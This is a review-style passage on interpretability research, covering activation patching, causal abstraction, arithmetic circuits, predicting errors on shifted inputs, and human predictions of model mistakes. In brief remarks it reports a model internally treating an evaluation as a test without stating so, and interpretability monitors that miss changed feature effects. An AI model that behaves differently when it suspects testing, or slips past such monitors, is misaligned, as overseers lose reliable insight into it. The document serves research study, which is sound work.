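Researchers can also intervene without a probe, using activation patching. They run a network on two inputs, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) demonstrates this on a network that classifies sounds. The network correctly identified one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. When the researchers copied one first-layer module's activity from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run, the network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed. Copying activity from modules in the second and third layers had the same effect.

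For this pair of recordings, the early modules carry enough information to determine the answer. This is not very surprising, because the later layers receive all their information about the sound through the early ones. The experiment shows where the information is, but not how the network uses it.

Researchers can also set a component to zero or to its average value instead of copying activity from another input. Zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use, so the network might fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Disabling a component can also have no effect even if the network normally uses it, because networks sometimes have backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled some components that helped GPT-2 complete sentences with the right name, other components took over some of the work.

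Large models also have too many components to patch one at a time. Cirillo and colleagues describe attribution patching, a method that needs less computation because it estimates the effect of every replacement from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation. For each component, it multiplies the difference in activity between the two runs by the slope of the output at the starting activity. This works if the output responds smoothly. If the output doesn't change until the activity crosses a threshold, the slope below the threshold is zero and the estimate misses the effect. Researchers therefore use attribution patching to pick out promising components, then patch those directly. Repeating such tests over many components can identify a circuit, the part of a network that produces most of a given behaviour.

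### Swapping one variable in a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction goes further by testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about forecasting errors, applies it to questions about whether an item's price lies within a range. A simple algorithm for this checks separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers yes only if both are true.

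A network might be asked whether an item's price falls between $5 and $10. The right answer is no for a $3 item, which is below the range, and for a $12 item, which is above it. If the network has a variable for whether the price is at least $5, replacing its value for the $3 item with its value for the $12 item should change the answer for the $3 item to yes.

| | Above $5? | Below $10? | Answer |
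|---|---|---|---|
| $3 item | no | yes | no |
| $12 item | yes | no | no |
| $3 item, with "above $5?" taken from the $12 item | yes | yes | yes |

Neither original question has the answer "yes", so the network couldn't produce that answer by copying it from the other run. A "yes" would be hard to explain unless the network handles the two comparisons separately and then combines them.

To make the swap, researchers first have to find the variable, which is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for a set of directions, Q, in the network's activity that carries it. The swap is then

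r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

where r_base is the activity for the question that receives the new value and r_source is the activity for the question that supplies it. The first term removes whatever lies along the chosen directions from r_base, and the second puts in what r_source has there. If the activity were just two numbers and the first held the variable, then r_base = (3, 5) and r_source = (8, 1) would give (8, 5). The search adjusts Q until as many swaps as possible have the effect that the algorithm predicts. The share that do, including those where the algorithm predicts no change, is the interchange intervention accuracy.

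This accuracy should be compared with the score of a swap that has no effect. If prices are equally likely to fall below, inside or above the range, swapping the first comparison between random pairs of questions should leave the answer unchanged two times in three, so a swap with no effect would score 67%. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be poor evidence for the algorithm, while 95% would be good evidence.

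Wu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price fell between two limits. Algorithms that compared the price with the limits predicted the effects of swaps much better than one that measured the price's distance from the middle of the range. All of these algorithms give the same answers, so testing Alpaca's answers alone could not have shown which ones fit better.

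However, the search can be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Distributed alignment search allows only linear directions, which makes such false matches harder to produce. Running the same search on an untrained network would still be sensible, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels.

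### How networks add

Addition is a good subject for these methods because everyone knows the right answers and several ways to reach them. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest, but much later in training it got nearly all the others right.

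By then the network was using trigonometry. It represented each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. It then combined the angles for a and b, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and scored each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort, but different values of k favour different wrong answers, so their total separates the right one clearly. When Nanda and colleagues removed these angles from the network's activity, it failed, and when they removed nearly everything else, it did no worse.

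The method works for pairs the network was not trained on, which a table would have no entry for, but only with numbers from 0 to 112, since the network cannot receive any others. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that slightly different networks solve the task with a second algorithm, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock". In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. Experts have disagreed about one of the best-studied small networks, so claims about much larger ones deserve some caution.

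Larger language models seemed to do arithmetic very differently. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined several, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and found a circuit made up largely of neurons that each apply a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and make every number in that range more likely. Another might make numbers that end in 8 more likely. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules, so a few more rules are enough to single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it explained most of the models' accuracy.

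Kantamneni and Tegmark revised that picture in 2025. They found that some of the same models represent numbers on a helix, with angles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by combining these angles much as the small network did. The two descriptions may overlap. An angle that repeats every 10 records a number's last digit, so neurons that respond to last digits could be part of a trigonometric method, and describing them one at a time would make the method look less orderly than it is.

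A heuristic can also work on unfamiliar cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of combining a last digit with a rough estimate works for pairs of numbers it has never seen, because there are only 100 pairs of last digits to learn. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. For 36 + 59 that allows an error of about 5%, but for a sum near 10,000 it allows only 0.05%. If a model used this method alone, it should make more mistakes as the numbers grow, and its wrong answers should be off by multiples of 10.

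### The difficulty of explaining a whole model

Each of these studies explains one behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain everything a network does by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe that move as a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly.

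One obstacle is that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a neuron takes part in several concepts and the connections between concepts overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two concepts can then have a strong connection even though they never occur together. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would see an instruction that the network never carries out. Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer network to make it possible to study these connections.

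Some researchers think the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons is exaggerated. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many people took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead attributes such mixed responses to ordinary design flaws and weak tools. In versions of that network with better designs, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from the same company, Goodfire. They report that neurons can be described briefly and that their responses are predictable.

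Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could save a lot of work by studying neurons directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them. They would still have to find out how the neurons combine. Nikankin and colleagues could describe individual neurons well, but it remained unclear whether those neurons together implement a bag of heuristics or a trigonometric method.

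Anthropic's team finds it tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output.

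The descriptions can be false, because the training does not penalise a false sentence that the second copy ignores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

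## Whether internal mechanisms predict behaviour on new inputs

Some researchers hope that examining a neural network's internal mechanisms will let them predict how it will handle new inputs. They hypothesize that a model will succeed on changed inputs if it uses the same correct mechanism on them as on familiar ones, and will usually fail if it doesn't.

A correct procedure that runs in full gives the right answer by definition, so if researchers could see that a model's whole mechanism was correct, they could conclude that it would succeed on new inputs. In practice they can measure only part of the mechanism, such as one variable or one set of neurons. The question is whether these partial measurements predict success, and whether they do so better than signals that are easier to obtain, such as the model's confidence.

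### Moving a variable into another question

Huang and colleagues tried to predict which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, would answer correctly. They changed each of five tasks in two ways.

| Task | Changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two names a short text doesn't repeat | Chinese names; reworded prompt | 98% | 83%; 71% |
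| Say whether a price lies in a range | Other currency symbol; typing errors | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Name a city's country | Labels in another language; different example cities | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer MMLU questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option stating that the answer is A | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages; reworded prompt | 97% | 96%; 92% |

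The changed questions are out of distribution relative to the original version of each task, but nobody checked whether they were also unlike the model's training data. The researchers chose changes that lower the model's accuracy but keep the method needed to answer the same.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, requires a hypothesis about how the model does the task. In the name task, the text might say that Anna and Tom were working at the school and Tom decided to give a book to someone, so the right answer is "Anna". Earlier research suggested that models work out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then output the name in that position. The method has four steps:

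1. Using original questions that the model answered correctly, find the part of its internal activity that carries this position. (This is the search for directions described in the previous section.)
2. Run the model on a new question, such as one about Li Bai and Du Fu in which Du Fu's name is repeated. Record the same part of the activity, which should now carry "first".
3. Insert it into a run on an original question that the model got right. If Anna and Tom are working and Anna gives the book, the model normally answers "Tom". If the inserted activity really carries "first", the answer should change to "Anna".
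4. Repeat this with k original questions. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer, or in another version the average probability of that answer.

A high score suggests that the model computed the position properly on the new question, while a low score suggests that something about the unfamiliar names disrupted the computation, so the model's own answer is probably wrong. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers, but it takes k extra runs for every prediction.

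Value probing is an alternative that takes less computation. Researchers train a linear classifier on correctly answered questions to read the variable's value, "first" or "second", from the same part of the activity. They then use the classifier's highest probability on a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. If the classifier assigns "first" a probability of 98%, the model will probably answer correctly, but if it assigns only 55%, the activity lies near the boundary between the two values and an error is more likely.

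### Where the prediction worked

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the name task with Chinese names, it scored 0.997. The model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its own answer, scored 0.767, value probing scored 0.611, and a probe that read the activity at the last token of the prompt scored 0.607.

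The researchers had trained the last-token probe on original questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.822 on questions of that kind but 0.444, slightly worse than guessing, on the reworded name task. The probe had apparently learned a sign of correctness that didn't carry over to the reworded task.

Another experiment with the city task suggests that internal evidence helps most when the change is large. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in a different country. Without this change, accuracy was 90%. The table shows the results by example country, using the best version of the confidence score for each.

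| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC, confidence | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence was just as good when the examples barely affected accuracy, but it became much less reliable as the model made more mistakes.

### Where it did not help

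On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. The last-token probe also beat counterfactual simulation on the original price questions, by 0.955 to 0.907. Huang and colleagues give a plausible reason for the MMLU result. The questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they are known to share is choosing a position in a list of options. A model can do that step correctly and still give a wrong answer because it got the law wrong.

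The near-perfect result on names is also less useful than it looks, because a few lines of code can find the unrepeated name and check the model's answer. The procedure for this task also allows researchers to work out the variable's expected value from the question instead of from the model's answer. If they do, they have supplied the right answer themselves. A high AUC then shows that the variable determines the model's answer, but not that the method would catch errors in answers that nobody could check.

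A variable can also control the answer without being a good predictor of whether the answer is correct. Variables whose swaps worked more reliably generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared once nearly all swaps worked. Some variables in the early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

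*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a model that judges whether computer programs are correct. Researchers might find the activity inside the model that switches its verdict from "no" to "yes", but the verdict could still be wrong. The study therefore separates predicting whether the program works from predicting whether the verdict is right.

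### Sums in digits and sums in words

Researchers can test the hypothesis without knowing the algorithm if models do well on one version of a task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and then on the same problems in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

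The researchers located each model's arithmetic circuit by attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron affects an answer. They compared the model's activity on an addition, such as 44 + 22, with its activity on the matching subtraction, 44 − 22. A neuron scored high if replacing its activity in the subtraction run with its activity from the addition run would push the model towards the answer it had given to the addition. The calculation uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it needs no answer key. The numeric circuit was the 1% of neurons that scored highest on problems written in digits.

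Two measures compare this circuit with what the model does on problems in words. Overlap applies to a whole format. If A and B are the circuits for digits and for English, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 neurons that share 25 have an overlap of 25/175, or 0.14. Loading applies to a single problem and is the sum of the attribution scores of the numeric circuit's neurons on that problem.

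The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages ranked in the same order by accuracy. In English, the two circuits shared about a quarter of their neurons, whereas random sets of this size would share about 1%. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The Italian correlation, 0.47, was not statistically significant.

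Thirteen models are too few to tell whether the languages really differ. The 95% interval for the Spanish correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.86, which includes the other two figures. A more capable model might also have higher accuracy and more overlap for some unrelated reason.

Comparing problems within one model avoids that issue. Loading was significantly higher on correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Among those models, the median correlations between loading and correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness. Some of the correlation may come from how hard the problems are, because a short sum could both engage the circuit strongly and be easy to get right. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with several other predictors, but not with the number of digits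 or terms in the problem.

They also checked the estimates by actually replacing the circuit's activity. The more this moved a model back towards its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much weaker for randomly chosen neurons.

### Failure is easier to predict than success

The models almost always got the problem wrong when loading was low, and they still made many mistakes when it was high, though fewer. This makes sense if the numeric circuit handles only part of the problem, because a model might misread an Italian number word and then add the wrong numbers correctly.

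The asymmetry is also less impressive in formats where models usually fail. Someone who predicted that the median model would fail every Italian problem would be right 93% of the time without looking inside the model.

Entropy, which takes less computation, predicted correctness as well or better. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is high when the model is uncertain. De Varda and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in correctness each predictor explained for Llama-3.1-8B.

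| Language | Loading on the numeric circuit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading still added information beyond entropy, and it matched or beat two probes trained on thousands of labelled examples. But if only one of these signals can be used, entropy is the better choice, and it requires no search for a circuit.

The most direct evidence that a *correct* mechanism matters comes from comparing two versions of the numeric circuit. When the researchers built the circuit only from sums that Llama had solved, loading correlated with correctness at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages. When they built it only from sums that Llama had got wrong, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.11. However, the second circuit was probably noisier because it was built from 400 sums rather than 1,600. A comparison with 400 solved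 sums would be fairer.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't show what the neurons compute. They might implement a general method of addition or a collection of narrow rules that happens to work for several formats. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no theory of when the relationship should hold.

### Ranking image models by their circuits

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of many models would do best on a new kind of picture. Their main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each model learned from three of these styles, and the researchers tried to predict its accuracy on the fourth.

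For each class and style, the researchers found the neurons whose removal most changed the score for the correct class, and measured how those neurons influenced one another. This gave a circuit for dogs in photographs, another for dogs in paintings, and so on. They then compared the circuits' structure on a scale from 0 to 1. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between class i's circuit in one style and class j's circuit in another, and there are c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

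CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose the dog circuits in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, the horse circuits have 0.6, and the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. It would be lower if the model recognised painted dogs differently from photographed ones, or if it used similar circuits for dogs and horses.

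The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style across 48 models. These models combined four network designs, four training methods and three regularisation settings. The best of three standard measures of similarity between activity patterns had a correlation of 0.58. On two collections with more classes, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79.

### What data the score needs

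In the abstract, the researchers ask whether a model's generalisation can be predicted from its "weights alone", but their method uses a good deal of data. They add small modules to a network, train the modules on labelled pictures in several styles, and run such pictures through the network to find the circuits. The method doesn't need pictures in the unseen style. When the researchers had pictures in only one style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

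Someone with those labelled pictures could instead hold some back and measure the model's accuracy on them. That simple method had a rank correlation of 0.73 on PACS, compared with 0.58 for the similarity measures and 0.88 for the circuits. The circuits therefore appear to add something, but their improvement over this method is about half their improvement over the similarity measures.

Tuning probably accounts for part of it. Banerjee and colleagues kept 30 neurons per layer on PACS, the number at which the correlation with accuracy on unseen styles peaked. The correlation was 0.71 with 5 neurons and 0.83 with 164. Most settings still beat 0.73, but finding the peak requires pictures in the new style. The best number was also different on the other collections, at 60 and 164.

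The mathematical guarantee is limited too. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has mean m and standard deviation σ across all possible styles. The researchers prove that if the models are ranked by their scores on M randomly drawn styles, the chance of getting the order wrong is at most σ²/(Mm²). If σ equals m and M is 3, this bound is one in three.

That result concerns the order of the circuit scores, not the order of the models' accuracies. To connect the two, Banerjee and colleagues assume monotonicity: a model that is more accurate over all styles also has a higher average circuit score. They offer a proof only for perfect accuracy and otherwise rely on their experiments. The assumption holds approximately, with a rank correlation of 0.88, since some pairs of models were in the wrong order. These were mainly models with very similar accuracies, so choosing the wrong one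 would often make little difference to accuracy.

### When new inputs change the mechanism

Experiments with much smaller models show that a model's behaviour on familiar inputs may not reveal the mechanism it will use on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but their answers differed on strings such as "())(", which satisfy only the first rule, showing that they had learned different things.

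Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow by looking at its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on. Some heads distinguished the positions where too many brackets had closed. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

The researchers disrupted the heads by making them attend equally to every earlier position. As expected, this worsened performance on the nesting rule in networks with one type of head but, surprisingly, it improved performance in networks with the other, more common type. The presence of these more common heads predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though they made it worse at doing so.

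This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, which assumes that internal evidence predicts success because it shows a mechanism that helps the model succeed. It is also a reason not to dismiss correlations just because an intervention fails to confirm them.

The effects of interventions on familiar inputs poorly predicted their effects on new ones. Disrupting the heads reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Some single-layer networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have been relying on that shortcut for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

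Larger, pretrained models can show similar changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features, which are patterns in a network's activity that represent something, such as a particular name. When the prompt's wording changed, the features still became active but had much less effect on the output. A monitor that checked only whether a feature was active would have missed this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature linked to refusing requests that was found using chat conversations but didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

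They also explain why more tests on the same data may not help. Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be detecting either doctors or men, and interventions on that data would give the same result either way. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job could show which of the two the neuron detects.

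### Finding more stable circuits

Some of these failures may come from the search for circuits rather than from the model. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few examples with equally good ones can substantially change the circuit the search finds. To address this, they repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components it selects consistently.

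With high statistical confidence, the decision about each such component stays the same under any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the probability of leaving out each example, τ is the share of searches that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, the guarantee covers five changes. On shifted images, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons.

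This should make circuits more useful for prediction, but it doesn't test prediction directly. The accuracy figures are for the extracted circuit alone, not the full model. The guarantee also covers only a few changes to the list of examples, which is very different from replacing every photograph with a cartoon.

### Using the predictions

The largest language model in the arithmetic study had 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues measured confidence on a 70-billion-parameter model but didn't run counterfactual simulation on it because of the computation required. All these methods need access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply them to the strongest commercial models. Li and colleagues mention an encouraging result from Anthropic, a commercial developer, where Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the length of a line of text. They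 used the model's attention patterns to predict a particular way to mislead it, then built an input that did so.

That prediction specified the error, whereas counterfactual simulation and circuit loading predict only whether an answer will be right, so they don't distinguish an unnecessary referral from a missed cancer. Li and colleagues could predict the answers themselves, but they had to distinguish only two main rules, and the answers were yes or no. For an open-ended question, researchers would have to know far more about the mechanism to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

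Even predicting correctness is harder in practice than an AUC suggests. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which is typical of an AUC of about 0.88. If a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, the method will flag 80 of the 100 wrong answers but also 180 of the 900 right ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged answers will be wrong. The flags could still be useful if a person can check those answers with little effort, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting answers automatically.

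It makes sense for developers to start with confidence or entropy, which take almost no extra computation, and add internal measurements where those signals are known to fail. The city task suggests that they fail when a change in the input causes many errors. To use that finding, developers would need labelled examples of the change, or another way to tell when new inputs differ enough to cause such errors.

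## Whether human-like understanding makes behaviour predictable

Most people who use a commercial model guess what it will do from the answers they have already seen, much as they would judge a new colleague. This works fairly well with people. Someone who can explain a difficult clause in a contract will nearly always notice a missing signature, so one good answer justifies trust in many others. If a model understood contracts as people do, the same approach ought to work for it.

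This argument combines three claims: that a model makes the mistakes people make, that it represents things internally as people do, and that people can predict what it will do. Any of them can be true while the others are false. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) note in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that early language models failed even at sums like 20 + 183. Few adults would fail at these, but the models failed so regularly that nobody used them for addition. A program that copied its exam answers from randomly chosen students would make human mistakes without representing anything about the subject, and nobody could predict its next mistake. The condition F_l = F_h, under which exams for people also work for models, concerns only the mistakes. A vision network can also resemble people in some respects and not others. *MAME*, a comparison of networks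 with human perception, found good agreement on high-level features of images but not on low-level processing.

People can wrongly predict a model's answer even when its reasoning is easy to follow. In a number game described in *CogGym* (2026), players see a few outputs of a hidden program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely. Every model tested rated it likely in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. The people seem to have weighed that rule against the fact that the numbers were all in the teens and thirties. Someone could have predicted the models' answer by noticing that models use the first simple rule they find, but not by relying on their own instincts. *CogGym* presents this case because people and models disagreed so strongly, which means it can't show how often such disagreements occur.

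### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's successes and failures on some questions to predict how it will do on others. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen how it answered another question, x′.

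Predictability matters because people choose what to use a model for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it 100 arithmetic questions and nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user reasonably assumes that it can do all three and asks 100 questions of each kind. The second model can do more, but it gets only 67% of its questions right, while the first gets 100%. The second user still receives 100 more right answers, along with 100 wrong ones, so the first user is better off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

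In the survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions didn't lead anyone to change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT to find pairs that would, and used those more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

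On 492 test pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also implied that people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's version of these beliefs to score eight language models. For each question the score is

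yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the belief that it would be right, and α is the weight given to the model's wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so that 1 means perfect foresight. Someone who needs to be 99% confident before using a model corresponds to α = 99.

| Confidence needed | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
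|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal appears in the table but is very small. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that people would have given the model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only about one percentage point. GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold is also less impressive than it looks. Someone who said "62%" for every question would score 0.57 with a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.46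 with one that is right 35% of the time, close to the actual scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca.

So the more secure finding is that people could barely predict which questions any of these models would get wrong. This is partly because the test paired questions at random for this comparison, and a model's answer about a television sitcom is almost no help in predicting whether it can do arithmetic. But people also mispredicted answers to some closely related questions. When Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, people raised their estimate that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

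Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models. Current models are right far more often, and people have had two more years to learn how models behave, so the results could have changed in either direction.

### Errors on easy questions

People rely heavily on difficulty when they judge each other's abilities. A student who solves the hardest problem on an exam can presumably solve the easiest. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this holds for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city near another city, answered science questions, and carried out office tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it, and tried 15 natural phrasings of each task.

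The models erred as people do to the extent that they generally did worse on questions people find harder. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could trust the models not to make mistakes. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, after correcting for guessing on multiple choice. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and it might get the same sum right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

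The larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, also declined to answer much less often. This can make answers less trustworthy even as accuracy improves. Suppose an old model answers 40% of questions correctly, gives no usable answer to 50% and gets 10% wrong. A new one gets 70% right, declines 2% and gets 28% wrong. Leaving out the questions without a usable answer, 29% of the new model's answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the old model's.

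Users could cope with this if they spotted the wrong answers, but in a second study, people who judged whether models' outputs were correct often accepted wrong ones. Only easy additions and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe, because anyone can check those. People recognised that some questions were hard but did not become suspicious enough of the answers.

These models are old, and the study excluded any that used tools or reasoned at length. A model that does arithmetic by running a program should not fail at 3913 + 92. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but anecdotes can't show how common the failures were. How hard a task seems to people probably still misleads them about whether a model can do it, as OpenAI's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests.

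### Teaching vision models to group things as people do

If uneven errors come from a model organising the world differently from people, changing that organisation should reduce them. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

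Lampinen and Greff belong to a Google DeepMind team that tried to correct this. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. It covers only 1,854 pictures, and a large model trained directly on so few would overfit and forget much of what it knew. The team therefore worked in three steps:

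1. They kept a strong vision model fixed and trained only a small adjustment to its output, so that its similarities matched people's choices. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets. The most that any model could achieve was about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other.
2. The teacher then judged ten million triplets from the much larger ImageNet collection.
3. They trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

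The judgements are probabilities, so they preserve some of people's uncertainty. If S_ab is the similarity between pictures a and b, the probability that a and b are the closest pair, leaving c as the odd one out, is

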